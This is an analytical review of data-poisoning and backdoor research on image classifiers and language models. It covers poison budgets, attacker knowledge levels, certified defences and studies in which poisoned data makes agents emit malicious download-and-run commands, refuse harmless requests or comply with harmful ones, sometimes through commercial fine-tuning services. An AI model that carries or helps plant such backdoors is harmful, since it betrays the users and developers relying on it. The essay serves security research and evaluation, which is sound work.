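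Those quantities are also the hardest to estimate. When Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts how much AI would help attackers in one scenario, the answers varied much more for the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than for the probabilities of success. Across the study's nine scenarios, neither low-level nor high-level attackers consistently gained more from AI, and no single factor explained most of the increase in risk. Murray and colleagues describe their results as tentative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. Their report covers cyberattacks in general and not backdoors, which have even less history to draw on.

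Putting an ASR straight into the third row would also be wrong, because the probability in the formula is the chance that the whole sequence of events takes place. For a web author, the poisoned pages have to get into the training data, the backdoor has to survive the rest of training, and someone has to present the trigger to the model. Most experiments start with the poisoned examples already in the training set. If the 70% in the table were only the success rate from that point on, and one attempt in ten got that far, the overall probability would be 7%. The weak group's expected damage would then fall to $280,000, well below the strong group's.

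Both meanings of "threat" are useful. A bank choosing a defence against a determined insider needs to know how well that insider could do, however rare such people are. If it is still deciding whether to have a defence at all, it also needs to know how often anyone will attack. Carlini and colleagues point out that when attacks are very unlikely and errors under attack would do little harm, a defence may not be worth even a small loss of the model's ordinary accuracy.

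### Reasoning from strong attackers to weak ones

The inequality also implies that if B(strong) is small, B(weak) is small too, as long as the strong attacker can do everything the weak one can and both face the same defence. What a result implies depends on whether it covers one attack or all possible attacks.

| Result for one attacker | Attackers with more options | Attackers with fewer options |
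|---|---|---|
| One attack succeeds 70% of the time | best result is at least 70% | nothing follows |
| One attack fails | nothing follows | nothing follows |
| Proof that no attack succeeds more than 10% of the time | nothing follows | best result is at most 10% |

Researchers who want a guarantee therefore try to prove it for the strongest attacker they can. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020) defines a certificate against poisoning as the guaranteed minimum amount of training data that an attacker must change to alter the model's answer to a particular input. One way to get such a guarantee is to divide the training data into separate parts, train a classifier on each part, and have the classifiers vote. Suppose 70 of 100 classifiers vote "stop sign" and 30 vote "speed limit". Each example an attacker adds goes into only one part, so 19 added examples can change at most 19 votes, and "stop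 sign" still wins by 51 to 49. This guarantee does not depend on what the attacker knows, so it holds even against someone who has read all the training code.

*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) and *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) both bound the worst case by assuming an attacker who knows the architecture, the initial weights, the data and the training settings. Their certificates therefore also cover attackers who know less.

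Failing to prove that a model is safe does not usually show that an attack exists, because the method of proof may be too crude. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) presents a sound and complete certification method for unmodified training. It never certifies a model that an attack in the stated class could defeat (soundness), and it never fails to certify one that is safe from the whole class (completeness).

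Even a correct certificate covers attackers with less knowledge but not those who poison more examples than it allows for. In the voting example, an ignorant attacker who poisons 1,000 examples is outside the guarantee. Certificates also apply only to particular inputs. Carlini and colleagues raise this limit for proofs of robustness to adversarial examples. It is a particular problem for backdoors, because a certificate for an unmarked stop sign does not cover the same sign with a sticker on it.

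Proofs about weak attackers do not carry over to strong ones. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that an attacker cannot plant a backdoor whose trigger works like a digital signature if the rule behind the trigger reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned examples. With such a backdoor, the attacker could easily produce new triggers, but no defender could feasibly work out the rule. However, if training on 500 labelled examples makes a model follow the rule, a defender with 500 labelled examples of their own can run the same training and obtain a working copy of it. The attacker therefore cannot plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

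The result assumes that the defender can obtain those examples, which access to the weights alone does not provide. More importantly, it does not apply to an attacker who writes the weights directly or controls the randomness used in training. Kaneko cites earlier work that built cryptographic backdoors in those ways. The proof therefore offers no reassurance about a malicious publisher of model weights, because a defence that works against a weaker attacker may fail against a stronger one.

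Evaluators most often forget the middle row of the table. When a strong attack fails, the defence may be good or the attack may be bad. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out that an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to show that no method does. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) concluded that much of the reported progress against white-box attackers was "illusory", because the attacks in the tests were too weak. That paper studied adversarial examples, but the same logic applies to backdoors.

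### The white-box sanity check

Research on adversarial examples has a test for bad attacks that follows from the floor argument. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so if a black-box attack does better than a white-box attack on the same model under the same rules, the white-box attack cannot be the best one available.

This happens because most white-box attacks rely on gradients, which show how the model's error would change if each pixel became slightly lighter or darker. The attack uses them to repeatedly change the image in ways that increase the error. Some defences make the gradients useless without making the model harder to fool. A gradient-based attack then fails, but a black-box attack, which doesn't use them, is unaffected.

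Athalye and colleagues give the example of thermometer encoding, a defence that converts each pixel's brightness into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change in brightness usually has no effect on the row and occasionally flips a digit, so an attack has no smooth slope to follow. The defence's developers combined it with adversarial training, in which a model learns from adversarial examples with the correct labels, and tested it on small colour photographs. The model classified 80% of images correctly under their white-box attack, but 67% when they used images crafted to fool a different model.

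The white-box attack produced an error rate of 20% and the black-box attack 33%. The best white-box attack therefore had to reach at least 33%, so the 80% accuracy figure was wrong, though this did not show by how much. Athalye and colleagues then designed a white-box attack that did not depend on the missing gradients, and it raised the error rate to 70%. Adversarial training alone would have kept errors to roughly 50%, so the extra defence had made the model easier to fool. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a 2018 conference whose developers had claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on unusable gradients, and they defeated six of those completely and one partly.

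Carlini and colleagues recommend the check to anyone evaluating a defence, and suggest looking closely at the images on which only the black-box attack succeeds. They also recommend similar checks. For instance, success should not fall when the attacker is allowed to change an image more, because the attacker can always make a smaller change than the limit allows.

Even heavily studied models can fail the check. *Square Attack* (2019) introduced a black-box attack based on random search, which outperformed white-box attacks on two standard adversarially trained classifiers of handwritten digits. Researchers had already attacked these models in many papers, mostly with white-box methods and without limits on computation. Passing the check proves little, because a white-box attack that succeeds 40% of the time passes against a black-box attack that succeeds 30% of the time, even if a better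 attack of either kind would reach 90%.

The check also applies to backdoors, with one change. Carlini and colleagues advise counting an image as fooled if *any* of the attacks fools it, which is fair because an attacker with a finished model can try several attacks on the same image. An attacker who poisons training data must choose one set of poisoned examples before the model is trained. Combining successes across several poisoned models would therefore credit the attacker with a result that no single attack achieved. If a poisoning attack that uses the victim's architecture does worse than one that guesses it, the evaluator should use the better attack's overall result for the well-informed attacker.

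## What can an attacker do with almost no knowledge of the model?

An attack that works for a weak attacker also works for a stronger one, so it matters how much the weakest attackers can achieve. In most poisoning research before 2017, the attacker knew the model or could see at least part of the training data. In 2017, Chen and colleagues proposed an attacker who had neither advantage and could only add a few labelled photographs to the training set of a face-recognition system.

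The number of photographs needed depended on the trigger. Five were enough to make the system mistake one particular face for someone else's in all ten repetitions. To make the system misidentify anyone who wore a certain pair of sunglasses, the attacker needed 57 photographs for a success rate above 90%. With black-framed glasses as the trigger, 57 photographs gave a success rate of only 7%, and the attacker needed about ten times as many. Chen and colleagues suggest that the sunglasses were easier to learn because they cover more of the face.

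These are tiny fractions of a training set of about 600,000 images, but 57 poisoned images would be about 11% of the images labelled as a typical target, because the set covered 1,283 people with about 470 images each on average. The attacker also knew more than the description suggests. Chen and colleagues made most of the poisoned images from a separate part of the same collection of YouTube videos that supplied the training images, so the attacker had similar faces, prepared in the same way. In a harder test, they photographed five friends wearing real sunglasses. With 40 poisoned images, the attack worked on every photograph of two of the friends, but even 200 were not enough for it to work on every photograph of any of the other three.

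### 250 documents

Language models learn from far more data than this, mostly during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, when they learn to predict text from the web. Earlier studies of pretraining poisoning assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the text, such as 0.1%. If so, attacks become impractical as models grow, because 0.1% of ten trillion tokens is ten billion. Souly and colleagues tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough.

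They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per weight, a ratio that uses computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount, which gave eight combinations of model size and amount of data. They trained each combination with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, three times each with different random seeds, for 72 models in total.

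A backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish is not a very useful attack, but researchers can measure it at any point in pretraining. They could not do the same with a backdoor that switches off refusals, because a model has to learn to refuse first. The measure was perplexity,

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p),

where p is the probability of each token in the text given what came before. Text in which every token was a blind pick from 50 equally likely ones would have a perplexity of 50. Souly and colleagues let each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, and their threshold for success was an increase of 50.

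With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 the attack failed. The 13-billion-weight models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest ones, but this didn't visibly protect them. The backdoor also appeared at similar points in training, after the models had been trained on similar numbers of poisoned documents.

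The paper's title fairly describes the number of poisoned documents needed as "near-constant", although testing only three document counts doesn't locate the minimum precisely. The minimum lies somewhere between 100 and 250, and could differ between model sizes by a factor of up to 2.5. That is still far less than the difference in how much clean data the models were trained on.

A second series of experiments used Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and a backdoor that switched the output from English to German. Souly and colleagues varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples the model had trained on. The attack worked about as well whether those examples came a quarter of the way through pretraining, halfway through or just before the end. However, poisoned examples were less effective when many of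 them fell in the same training step. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour.

### Fine-tuning and decay

The pattern also held in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, on data meant to make it comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect. They fitted a formula to the results,

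ASR = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β),

where n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples. According to the formula, an ASR of 80% takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000, and about 34 in one of 100,000. They warn that many other formulas would fit about as well, so it is best read as a summary of these runs and not as a law.

They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service, without access to its weights. For the language-switching backdoor, ASR passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the weights, mattered much more. When they reduced it sixteenfold, the number of poisoned examples needed to reach 80% ASR rose from 20 to 90. An attacker who doesn't know the developer's settings therefore can't know how many examples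 will be enough.

All these success rates were measured immediately after the poisoning, and further training on clean data reduced them. In pretraining, they fell slowly. The decline in one experiment was roughly logarithmic, so each further drop took much more clean data than the last. In fine-tuning, when all the poisoned examples came at the start, training on 100,000 clean examples brought the success rate close to zero.

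Souly and colleagues also simulated the safety training that a chat model normally receives. Since answering in German stood in for harmful behaviour, they trained the models to answer German questions in English. About 100 such examples cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's ASR to below 30%, and the same kind of training brought Pythia's almost to zero. This test favoured the defender, who in practice would not know which behaviour to train against. But Souly and colleagues state that they did not test realistic post-training or demonstrate a complete attack on a finished product. Hu and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that such backdoors survive later training, but its results do not support that claim.

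### A backdoor that survives the rest of training

Hu and colleagues tested directly whether a backdoor survives. Their attacker can only add text to the pretraining data and does not know the model's architecture, the rest of the data, the training settings or the format of the finished agent's instructions. The researchers assume that the poisoned documents reach the training set and are randomly positioned within it.

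The experiment used models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights, trained from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poisoned. Each model then went through three stages of training on clean data: fine-tuning on example answers, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. This produced agents that turn requests into commands for a computer to run. The attack succeeded if the agent produced a command that would download and run the attacker's program.

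The table gives success rates after all this training, averaged over three runs, both per try (Pass@1) and for 32 tries at each prompt (Pass@32).

| Model size | File-path trigger, Pass@32 | File-path trigger, Pass@1 | Rare-string trigger, Pass@32 | Rare-string trigger, Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

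In the largest model, the file-path trigger let an attacker who knew nothing about the training make an agent run a malicious command on half of all tries. Three stages of clean training did not remove the backdoor but made it easier to detect. Straight after pretraining, Pass@32 for this trigger ranged from 1.3% to 85.0% across the three runs, because the model had not yet learned the format of the agent's conversations. After the first stage of fine-tuning, it ranged from 83.8% to 97.7%. A developer who tested the model only at the end of pretraining could easily have missed the backdoor.

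The results also vary widely between runs. For the middle-sized model with the file-path trigger, Pass@1 was 1.5% in the worst run and 25.7% in the best. The attacker in this scenario depends on a single run by the developer and cannot control its result.

The wording of the poisoned documents also made a large difference. Hu and colleagues tried two versions, and the less effective one, with the same budget and the same lack of knowledge, gave a Pass@32 of 3.2% for file paths and 0.0% for the rare string in the largest model. Anyone who had tested only that version would have concluded that this attacker poses little danger.

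The two tests used different requests as well as different triggers, so the gap between 92.7% and 10.5% may partly reflect how well the malicious command fitted the request, and not just the advantage of an ordinary-looking trigger over a strange one. The file paths appeared in requests to set up a system, where downloading and running a script is natural. The rare string appeared beside unrelated tasks, from which Hu and colleagues had removed anything that involved downloading or installing.

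The controls leave a similar gap. Hu and colleagues measured the very low false-trigger rates on ordinary command-line tasks and trigger-free versions of the rare-string prompts, but they don't report a test on setup requests with file paths from outside the trigger family. The poisoning clearly caused the malicious command, since clean models never produced it, but it is unclear how much the poisoned models were responding to the path and how much to the kind of request.

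### Do larger models keep more of the poison?

Success rose with model size for both triggers. All three models in the main experiment were trained on the same 100 billion tokens, including the same amount of poison, so the comparison isolates the effect of model size fairly well. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable, but they acknowledge that they are guessing about whether the trend continues to models hundreds of times larger.

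There is some evidence that larger models do not retain every kind of poison more firmly. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes poisoned text, in the form of public discussions, that made models prefer one entity to another without a trigger. After fine-tuning, a model with 65 million weights kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion weights kept less than 15%. However, these models were mostly smaller than those of Hu and colleagues, and a mild preference is very different from a malicious command.

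### Comparing the budgets

Both studies describe the amount of poison as small, but the main attack by Hu and colleagues used about 240 times as many poisoned tokens as Souly and colleagues did. Hu and colleagues used 100 million tokens, which was 0.1% of 100 billion, while Souly and colleagues used 250 documents of about 1,680 tokens each. Hu and colleagues' documents were shorter, at about 200 tokens each.

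| Study | Poisoned documents | Poisoned tokens | Share of training text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | 250 | 420,000 | 0.00016% (13 billion weights) to 0.0035% (600 million) | success at every size, before any later training |
| Hu and colleagues | about 500,000 | 100 million | 0.1% | Pass@32 of 92.7% (file paths) and 10.5% (rare string) |
| Hu and colleagues | 50,000 | 10 million | 0.01% | Pass@32 of 0.8% (rare string) |
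| Hu and colleagues | 2,500 | 500,000 | 0.0005% | Pass@32 of 1.4% (rare string) |
| Hu and colleagues | 250 | 50,000 | 0.00005% to 0.0003% | 0.0% in all five runs |

The rows for Hu and colleagues are for the 4-billion-weight model after all training, except the last row, which covers all three model sizes and both triggers.

The fourth row is the closest match to Souly and colleagues in number of tokens. Only 14 of the 1,000 prompts produced the command at least once in 32 tries (a Pass@32 of 1.4%), and Pass@1 was 0.07%, or about one try in 1,400. Hu and colleagues emphasise that the backdoor survived even in this setting, which is strictly true because the same tasks never produced the command without the trigger.

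The two studies are compatible. Producing gibberish is probably much easier to learn than producing one exact command in a suitable context, and Souly and colleagues measured success before any later training could weaken the backdoor. Their finding that 250 documents are enough applies to one simple behaviour in a model that has only been pretrained. For a malicious agent that has been through the rest of its training, the only published test of 250 documents in the table found no effect.

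The lower-rate runs are also too noisy to show how success depends on the amount of poison. Each is a single run, and the attack did better at 0.0005% than at 0.01%. In another run, a 1.7-billion-weight model trained on 40 billion tokens with 50,000 poisoned documents had a Pass@32 of 20.8% for the rare string. With about ten times as many poisoned documents in 100 billion tokens, a model of the same size averaged 4.0%. More poison presumably doesn't weaken a backdoor, so much of both differences is probably due to variation between runs.

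### Count or percentage?

If a backdoor's success depends on the number of poisoned training examples, an attacker needs no more of them as the training set grows, so collecting more clean data does not protect the developer. If it depends on the percentage of examples that are poisoned, the attacker has to add more as the training set grows.

*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest further evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their percentage. The researchers fine-tuned agents to add a malicious action when a trigger was present, and varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately over 161 runs. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 90%, even when nearly half of the data was poisoned. Most runs with about 1,000 or more did. The researchers found no steady trend when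 they grouped the runs by percentage. Their attacker controls all of training, so the study provides little evidence about attackers who know almost nothing about the model.

Their threshold is about ten times the 50 to 90 examples that Souly and colleagues needed for language switching in GPT-3.5 Turbo. A count that stays constant across dataset sizes can evidently still differ between behaviours, models and training methods. Chance played a large part near the threshold. Four runs that differed only in random seed ended with attack success rates between 23% and 99.7%.

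The proportion of poisoned to clean examples did affect how well hidden the backdoor was. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of the 36 models with a working backdoor showed the malicious behaviour on at most 2% of inputs without the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 met that limit. The clean examples taught the model when not to show the malicious behaviour, and with too few of them it also showed it on ordinary requests.

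In a different kind of poisoning, the attack's success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples rather than the number. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a chat model on answers that subtly favoured a particular entity, then measured how often the model named it as a favourite. The main version has no trigger, and the preference is meant to show in ordinary conversation. With the poison rate held at 40%, 2,000 poisoned examples in a dataset of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 in a dataset of 10,000. This comparison covers one model and one target, at a much higher poison rate than a web author could expect to achieve.

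A plausible explanation for the difference is whether the clean data argues against the poison. If the trigger is a string that never occurs in clean text, no clean example shows the model what to do after it. More clean data dilutes the poisoned examples but doesn't contradict them. If the target is a general preference, every ordinary answer without the preference is a small lesson in the opposite direction, and the outcome depends on the balance between the two. The same should be true of general damage to a model. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) measures such damage as

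damage = (perplexity of the poisoned model on clean text / perplexity of a clean model) − 1,

and studies it as a function of the poison rate. There, too, the rate alone does not settle the outcome, because sensitivity to poison also depends on the size of the model and how far its training has progressed.

If this explanation is right, an attacker using an ordinary trigger, such as a politician's name or a common file path, would need more poisoned documents for a larger training set, though perhaps not proportionally more. Ordinary triggers also occur in clean text, usually without the behaviour the attacker wants, and the number of those occurrences grows with the training set. None of the experiments described here tests this properly. Hu and colleagues tested the file-path trigger with small numbers of documents, but success was at or near zero in every case, so the results can't show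 whether a larger training set requires more of them.

Many other experiments change the number of poisoned examples and their percentage together, so the results can't show which one matters. In the study of public discussions, poison rates of 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.1% increased the smallest model's preference for the favoured entity by 3.0, 9.5 and 18.6 percentage points over a clean model. The total amount of text stayed the same, so the number of poisoned examples rose a hundredfold too. Separating the two effects requires holding one fixed and varying the other, as Souly and colleagues and Pallakonda and colleagues did.

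### A single poisoned example

An attacker can backdoor some simple models with a single poisoned training example. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves this for an attacker who has seen none of the training examples. Earlier proofs for a single example needed an attacker who knew all of them.

The idea is easiest to see in a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature of the input by a weight, adds up the results and chooses one of two labels according to whether the total is positive or negative. During training, each example pulls the weights in its own direction. Suppose that there are n clean examples, that none is longer than R (treating each example as a vector), and that the cosine of the angle between the poisoned example and any clean one is at most τ, whether positive or negative. Each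 clean example can then pull against the poisoned one with a strength of at most τR, and all of them together with at most nτR. The poisoned example pulls with a strength equal to its own length, r. The model is certain to learn it if

r × (r − nτR) > 1/C,

where C determines how strongly training favours fitting the data over keeping the weights small.

The attacker doesn't need to see the data because, when the data has many features, a direction chosen at random is very likely to be almost perpendicular to every clean example. That makes τ small. But with 10,000 clean examples and τ = 0.15, the guarantee requires a poisoned example about 1,500 times as long as the longest clean one, and doubling the dataset doubles that length. One poisoned example is enough only because it becomes more extreme as the dataset grows, so the theorem gives little support to the idea that a fixed number of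 ordinary-looking poisoned examples works at any scale.

The one important exception arises when the clean data does not vary in some direction, for example because a certain pixel is black in every image, and the attacker knows this. Then τ is zero and the required length no longer depends on n. The poisoned linear model also gives exactly the same outputs as a clean one on all clean inputs, so no test of clean accuracy could reveal the backdoor.

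The attacker in the theorem still knows the type of model, the learning algorithm and its settings, the number of training examples, and limits on the size of the inputs and outputs. Hu and colleagues' attacker knows none of this for certain. For models that predict a number instead of a label, the theorem's attacker must also be able to query the finished model. The extension to ReLU networks, a common type of neural network, requires very wide layers and weights that move only slightly from their random starting values during training. It also requires the attacker to know how sharply the network's output can change near the poisoned example. Large language models are far from meeting these conditions.

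Peinemann and colleagues tested the attack on seven standard datasets. A single poisoned example was enough to plant the backdoor, and it could often be much shorter than the theorem requires. For a spam filter, neither the poisoned example nor the trigger was longer than the longest clean example. For a classifier of small photographs, the poisoned example was within the normal range, but the trigger added to each test image was about four times as long as the longest clean image and would have obscured the picture. The researchers did not study whether a defender could detect the poisoned example. At the lengths the proof requires, a simple check for extreme values might well remove it before training.

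## How much do extra knowledge and control add?

An attacker who has all of a weaker attacker's options and faces the same defence can do at least as well. To measure how much better, researchers have to change only the attacker, which in practice means comparing results within a single study.

### Knowing the architecture and the data

*Poison in the Well* and *The Eminence in Shadow* each introduce an attack on image classifiers and test it at three levels of attacker knowledge. The attacker uses a surrogate model to prepare a faint pattern, then adds a few images containing that pattern to the victim's training set. At a poison rate of 0.01%, that means five images out of 50,000. An attacker who knows more can use a surrogate closer to the victim's model.

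Each figure in the table is the average of 18 success rates reported in *The Eminence in Shadow*, covering three networks, three datasets, and both clean-label and dirty-label poisoning.

| Attacker's knowledge | Convolutional networks | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| White-box: architecture and similar data | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| Grey-box: similar data, different architecture | 99.7% | 94.6% |
| Black-box | 99.9% | 93.3% |

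For convolutional networks, the older standard design for image classifiers, the attackers who knew less did slightly better. In one case the white-box attack succeeded 94.3% of the time and the black-box attack 100%. These results fail the white-box sanity check, though when black-box attacks succeed this often, even the best white-box attack could do little better.

Knowledge did help against transformers, the design that language models also use. The black-box attacker failed 6.7% of the time and the white-box attacker 0.9%, and the largest gap for any one network and dataset was 12.5 percentage points. The less informed attackers had prepared their trigger on a convolutional network, a different kind of model from the victim's. Most of the loss appears between the white-box and grey-box rows, which suggests that the architecture mattered more than anything else the black-box attacker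 lacked. It is not quite clear what else that attacker lacked. By definition, a black-box attacker should know nothing about the task or data, but when Feng and colleagues describe the experiments, they mention only a mismatched architecture, which the grey-box attacker also had.

On the two CIFAR datasets, attackers with less knowledge also generally did more damage to clean accuracy, which the success rates don't measure. White-box attacks left the convolutional networks' clean accuracy within one percentage point of an unattacked network's, while black-box attacks lowered it by 0.6 to 3.6 points. On the third dataset, TinyImageNet, every attack noticeably lowered clean accuracy, and the white-box attack lowered it the most.

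*Poison in the Well* does more to separate knowledge of the data from knowledge of the architecture. In its dirty-label tests on CIFAR-10, attackers who had part of the training data usually succeeded more than 99% of the time, whether or not they knew the architecture. The data-free attacker, who didn't know the architecture either, succeeded 91.3% of the time against one network and 85.9% against another, so access to the data added up to about 14 percentage points. On TinyImageNet, the data-free attacker reached 100% against both networks, so access to the data could not have raised the success rate.

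Feng and colleagues also ran their attack with a much fainter trigger, which lowered the success rates enough that differences could appear.

| Victim's network | Surrogate: ResNet-18 | Surrogate: ResNet-34 | Surrogate: VGG-13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 39.5% | 41.5% | 29.4% |
| ResNet-34 | 46.4% | 50.0% | 42.7% |
| VGG-13 | 20.0% | 56.8% | 21.1% |

An attacker who knows the victim's architecture uses a surrogate with the same architecture. That was the best choice for only one of the three victims. Matching surrogates averaged 36.9%, compared with 39.5% for mismatched ones. Against VGG-13, an attacker who wrongly guessed ResNet-34 would have done more than twice as well as one who knew the architecture. The paper gives one number per combination, with no spread between runs, so some of these differences are probably due to chance. Still, the results show no sign that knowing the architecture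 helps when all the candidates are convolutional networks.

The choice of attack mattered far more than the level of knowledge. On CIFAR-10, Feng and colleagues report 99.0% for their own attack and 39.1% for the best earlier attack they compared it with. This 60-point gap is several times larger than any they found between knowledge levels. It probably overstates the new attack's advantage, because they also report that the earlier attacks need at least five times as many poisoned images to reach 90%.

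### Seeing inside the model or trying things out

Knowing a model's architecture is a modest advantage compared with having its trained weights. With the weights, an attacker can compute gradients and use them to estimate how much each candidate example would strengthen the backdoor. An attacker without the weights can still do trial runs if they have somewhere to run them. Muhamed and colleagues compared the two approaches.

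Researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, an open chat model, with three backdoors. One made it refuse harmless requests, another made it answer with a destructive command, and the third made it agree to harmful requests. Within each test, the attacker could choose only which examples to poison, and attack success ranged from 3% to 80% depending on that choice.

The next table gives success rates when every attacker had 1,500 trial runs.

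| What guided the choice | Refusal | Command | Harmful compliance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients, then trial results | 58% | 68% | 41% | 56% |
| Trial results for random choices | 39% | 76% | 52% | 56% |
| Trial results, used more efficiently | 72% | 92% | 67% | 77% |

The attacker in the first row had everything the random searcher had, plus a view of the model's insides. This was worth 19 points for the refusal backdoor, but cost 8 points for the command and 11 for harmful compliance, and on average it was worth nothing. Making better use of the trial results was worth 21 points. (The paper's headline gain of 30 points compares its own method after 1,500 trial runs with gradient-based methods after ten.)

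Gradients were more useful when trial runs were scarce. With ten runs, the same gradient-based method averaged 40%, compared with 24% for a typical random choice. On a much smaller model, where a trial took about a minute, a gradient-based method reached 36% with ten runs, but random search overtook it before either had used a hundred. Random search then levelled off at around 44%. The gradient-based method reached 54% with 1,500 runs, while the method that relied on trial results reached 68% with about 370. Gradients therefore saved this attacker some dozens of trial runs and led to a better final result than random search, but they did not make up for poor use of the trial results.

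Part of the explanation is that the gradient methods score each example separately and add up the scores. Examples interact during training, and several that work well alone may be redundant together. The estimates can also mislead an attacker who relies on them too heavily. When Muhamed and colleagues enlarged the pool of candidates from 900 to 50,000 without changing the attacker's knowledge of the model, the gradient method found examples with higher estimated strength, but its measured success fell from 36% to 16%.

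Access to the weights may still be useful. An attacker who has them could also use the method in the last row, and someone may find a better way to use gradients.

An attacker who relies on trial runs also knows something about the victim. In each trial in the table, the attacker fine-tuned the victim's base model on the victim's clean examples and measured how well the backdoor worked. A contractor who supplies a small part of a company's data would have to guess the base model and the clean examples.

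Three further tests show how much the attacker needs to get right. In the first, the attacker actually had no access to the weights. Muhamed and colleagues fine-tuned Kimi-K2.5, a model with a trillion weights, through a commercial service that accepts training data and lets customers query the result but exposes no weights or gradients, so the gradient-based methods could not run. With 200 trial runs and two poisoned examples, their method reached 72% for the refusal backdoor. The best of 200 random choices reached 46%, and the average random choice reached 16%. Anyone with an account and some money could run this kind of test, though a provider might notice 200 nearly identical fine-tuning jobs.

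In the second test, the attacker rehearsed on a different model from the target. Muhamed and colleagues took the examples that worked best on Llama-3-8B and tried them on nine other models without further adjustment. They compared the best of ten chosen sets with the best of ten random ones. The chosen sets did better on six of the nine models for refusal, six for harmful compliance and four for the command. That is 16 of 27 comparisons, only slightly more than expected by chance. Even picking the best of ten requires some way to test the sets on the new model. Most of the benefit of rehearsal therefore seems to depend on using the target model or a similar one.

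The last test doubled the amount of clean data and kept the poisoned examples the same. The success rate dropped to 0% when training processed all the examples at once, as in the attacker's rehearsals. With the more usual procedure of training on small random batches, some runs still reached up to 71%. With so few poisoned examples, a choice that works very well for one dataset size and training procedure can fail completely for another, and a real attacker may not know the size or the procedure.

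Computing power can replace some of this missing access. Muhamed and colleagues ran about 1,500 small-scale trials, which took about three minutes each on one high-end processor, and only ten full-size trials, which took about 40 minutes each. Running all 1,500 at full size would have taken around a thousand hours. They put the cost of a practical search at $75 to $150. Their search averaged 69% across the three backdoors, compared with 49% for the best gradient-based method and 28% for random choices, both of which had only the ten full-size trials. Two attackers with the same access and the same number of poisoned examples can therefore differ by about 40 points if one pays for more trials.

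Muhamed and colleagues did not test any defences, so their results don't show whether the examples they chose are easier or harder to detect than random ones.

### Full control of fine-tuning

An attacker who can only supply data has to keep the poison rate low to avoid notice, but a company that trains and publishes a model does not have to. Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, gave their attacker full control of fine-tuning and raised the poison rate from 5% to 33%, 50% and 100%.

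Five attacks were meant to make Llama-2-7B-chat, an older open chat model, biased for or against abortion, Joe Biden or OpenAI. Two used particular words as the trigger, and three used the topic itself. Another language model rated the negativity of each answer from 0 to 1, and the clean model's answers averaged 0.13. A score of 0.40 means that the answers were moderately negative on average, not that the attack succeeded 40% of the time. It could come from a few very hostile answers or many slightly critical ones.

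Here are the scores for the attacks that aimed at a negative bias, averaged over the three topics. The names are the researchers' own.

| Attack | Trigger | 5% poisoned | 33% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBA | words | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| EmbedX | words | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| VPI | topic | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| SFT | topic | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.42 |
| DPO | topic | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.34 |

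CBA became more effective each time the poison rate rose. SFT, which is ordinary fine-tuning on biased answers, had no effect until the poison rate reached 100%, when its effectiveness jumped. VPI did not improve, and DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, became less effective and then more effective. Das and colleagues write that every attack except EmbedX generally became more effective as the poison rate rose, but among these four that is true only of CBA. Repeating CBA and SFT on a model with 13 billion weights gave almost the same numbers, so the patterns for those two attacks are probably real.

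At 100%, the training data contains no ordinary examples, so the backdoor may also affect ordinary requests, as it did in Pallakonda and colleagues' experiments. Das and colleagues measured negativity only on the target topics, so the jump they found for SFT could come from a model that had become more negative about everything, which would be a general bias more than a backdoor.

DPO's highest single score, 0.61 for Joe Biden at a poison rate of 5%, came from a model whose accuracy on a standard multiple-choice exam had fallen from 46% to 21%, when guessing would get about 25%. A customer could reject that model for its low accuracy without using a backdoor detector.

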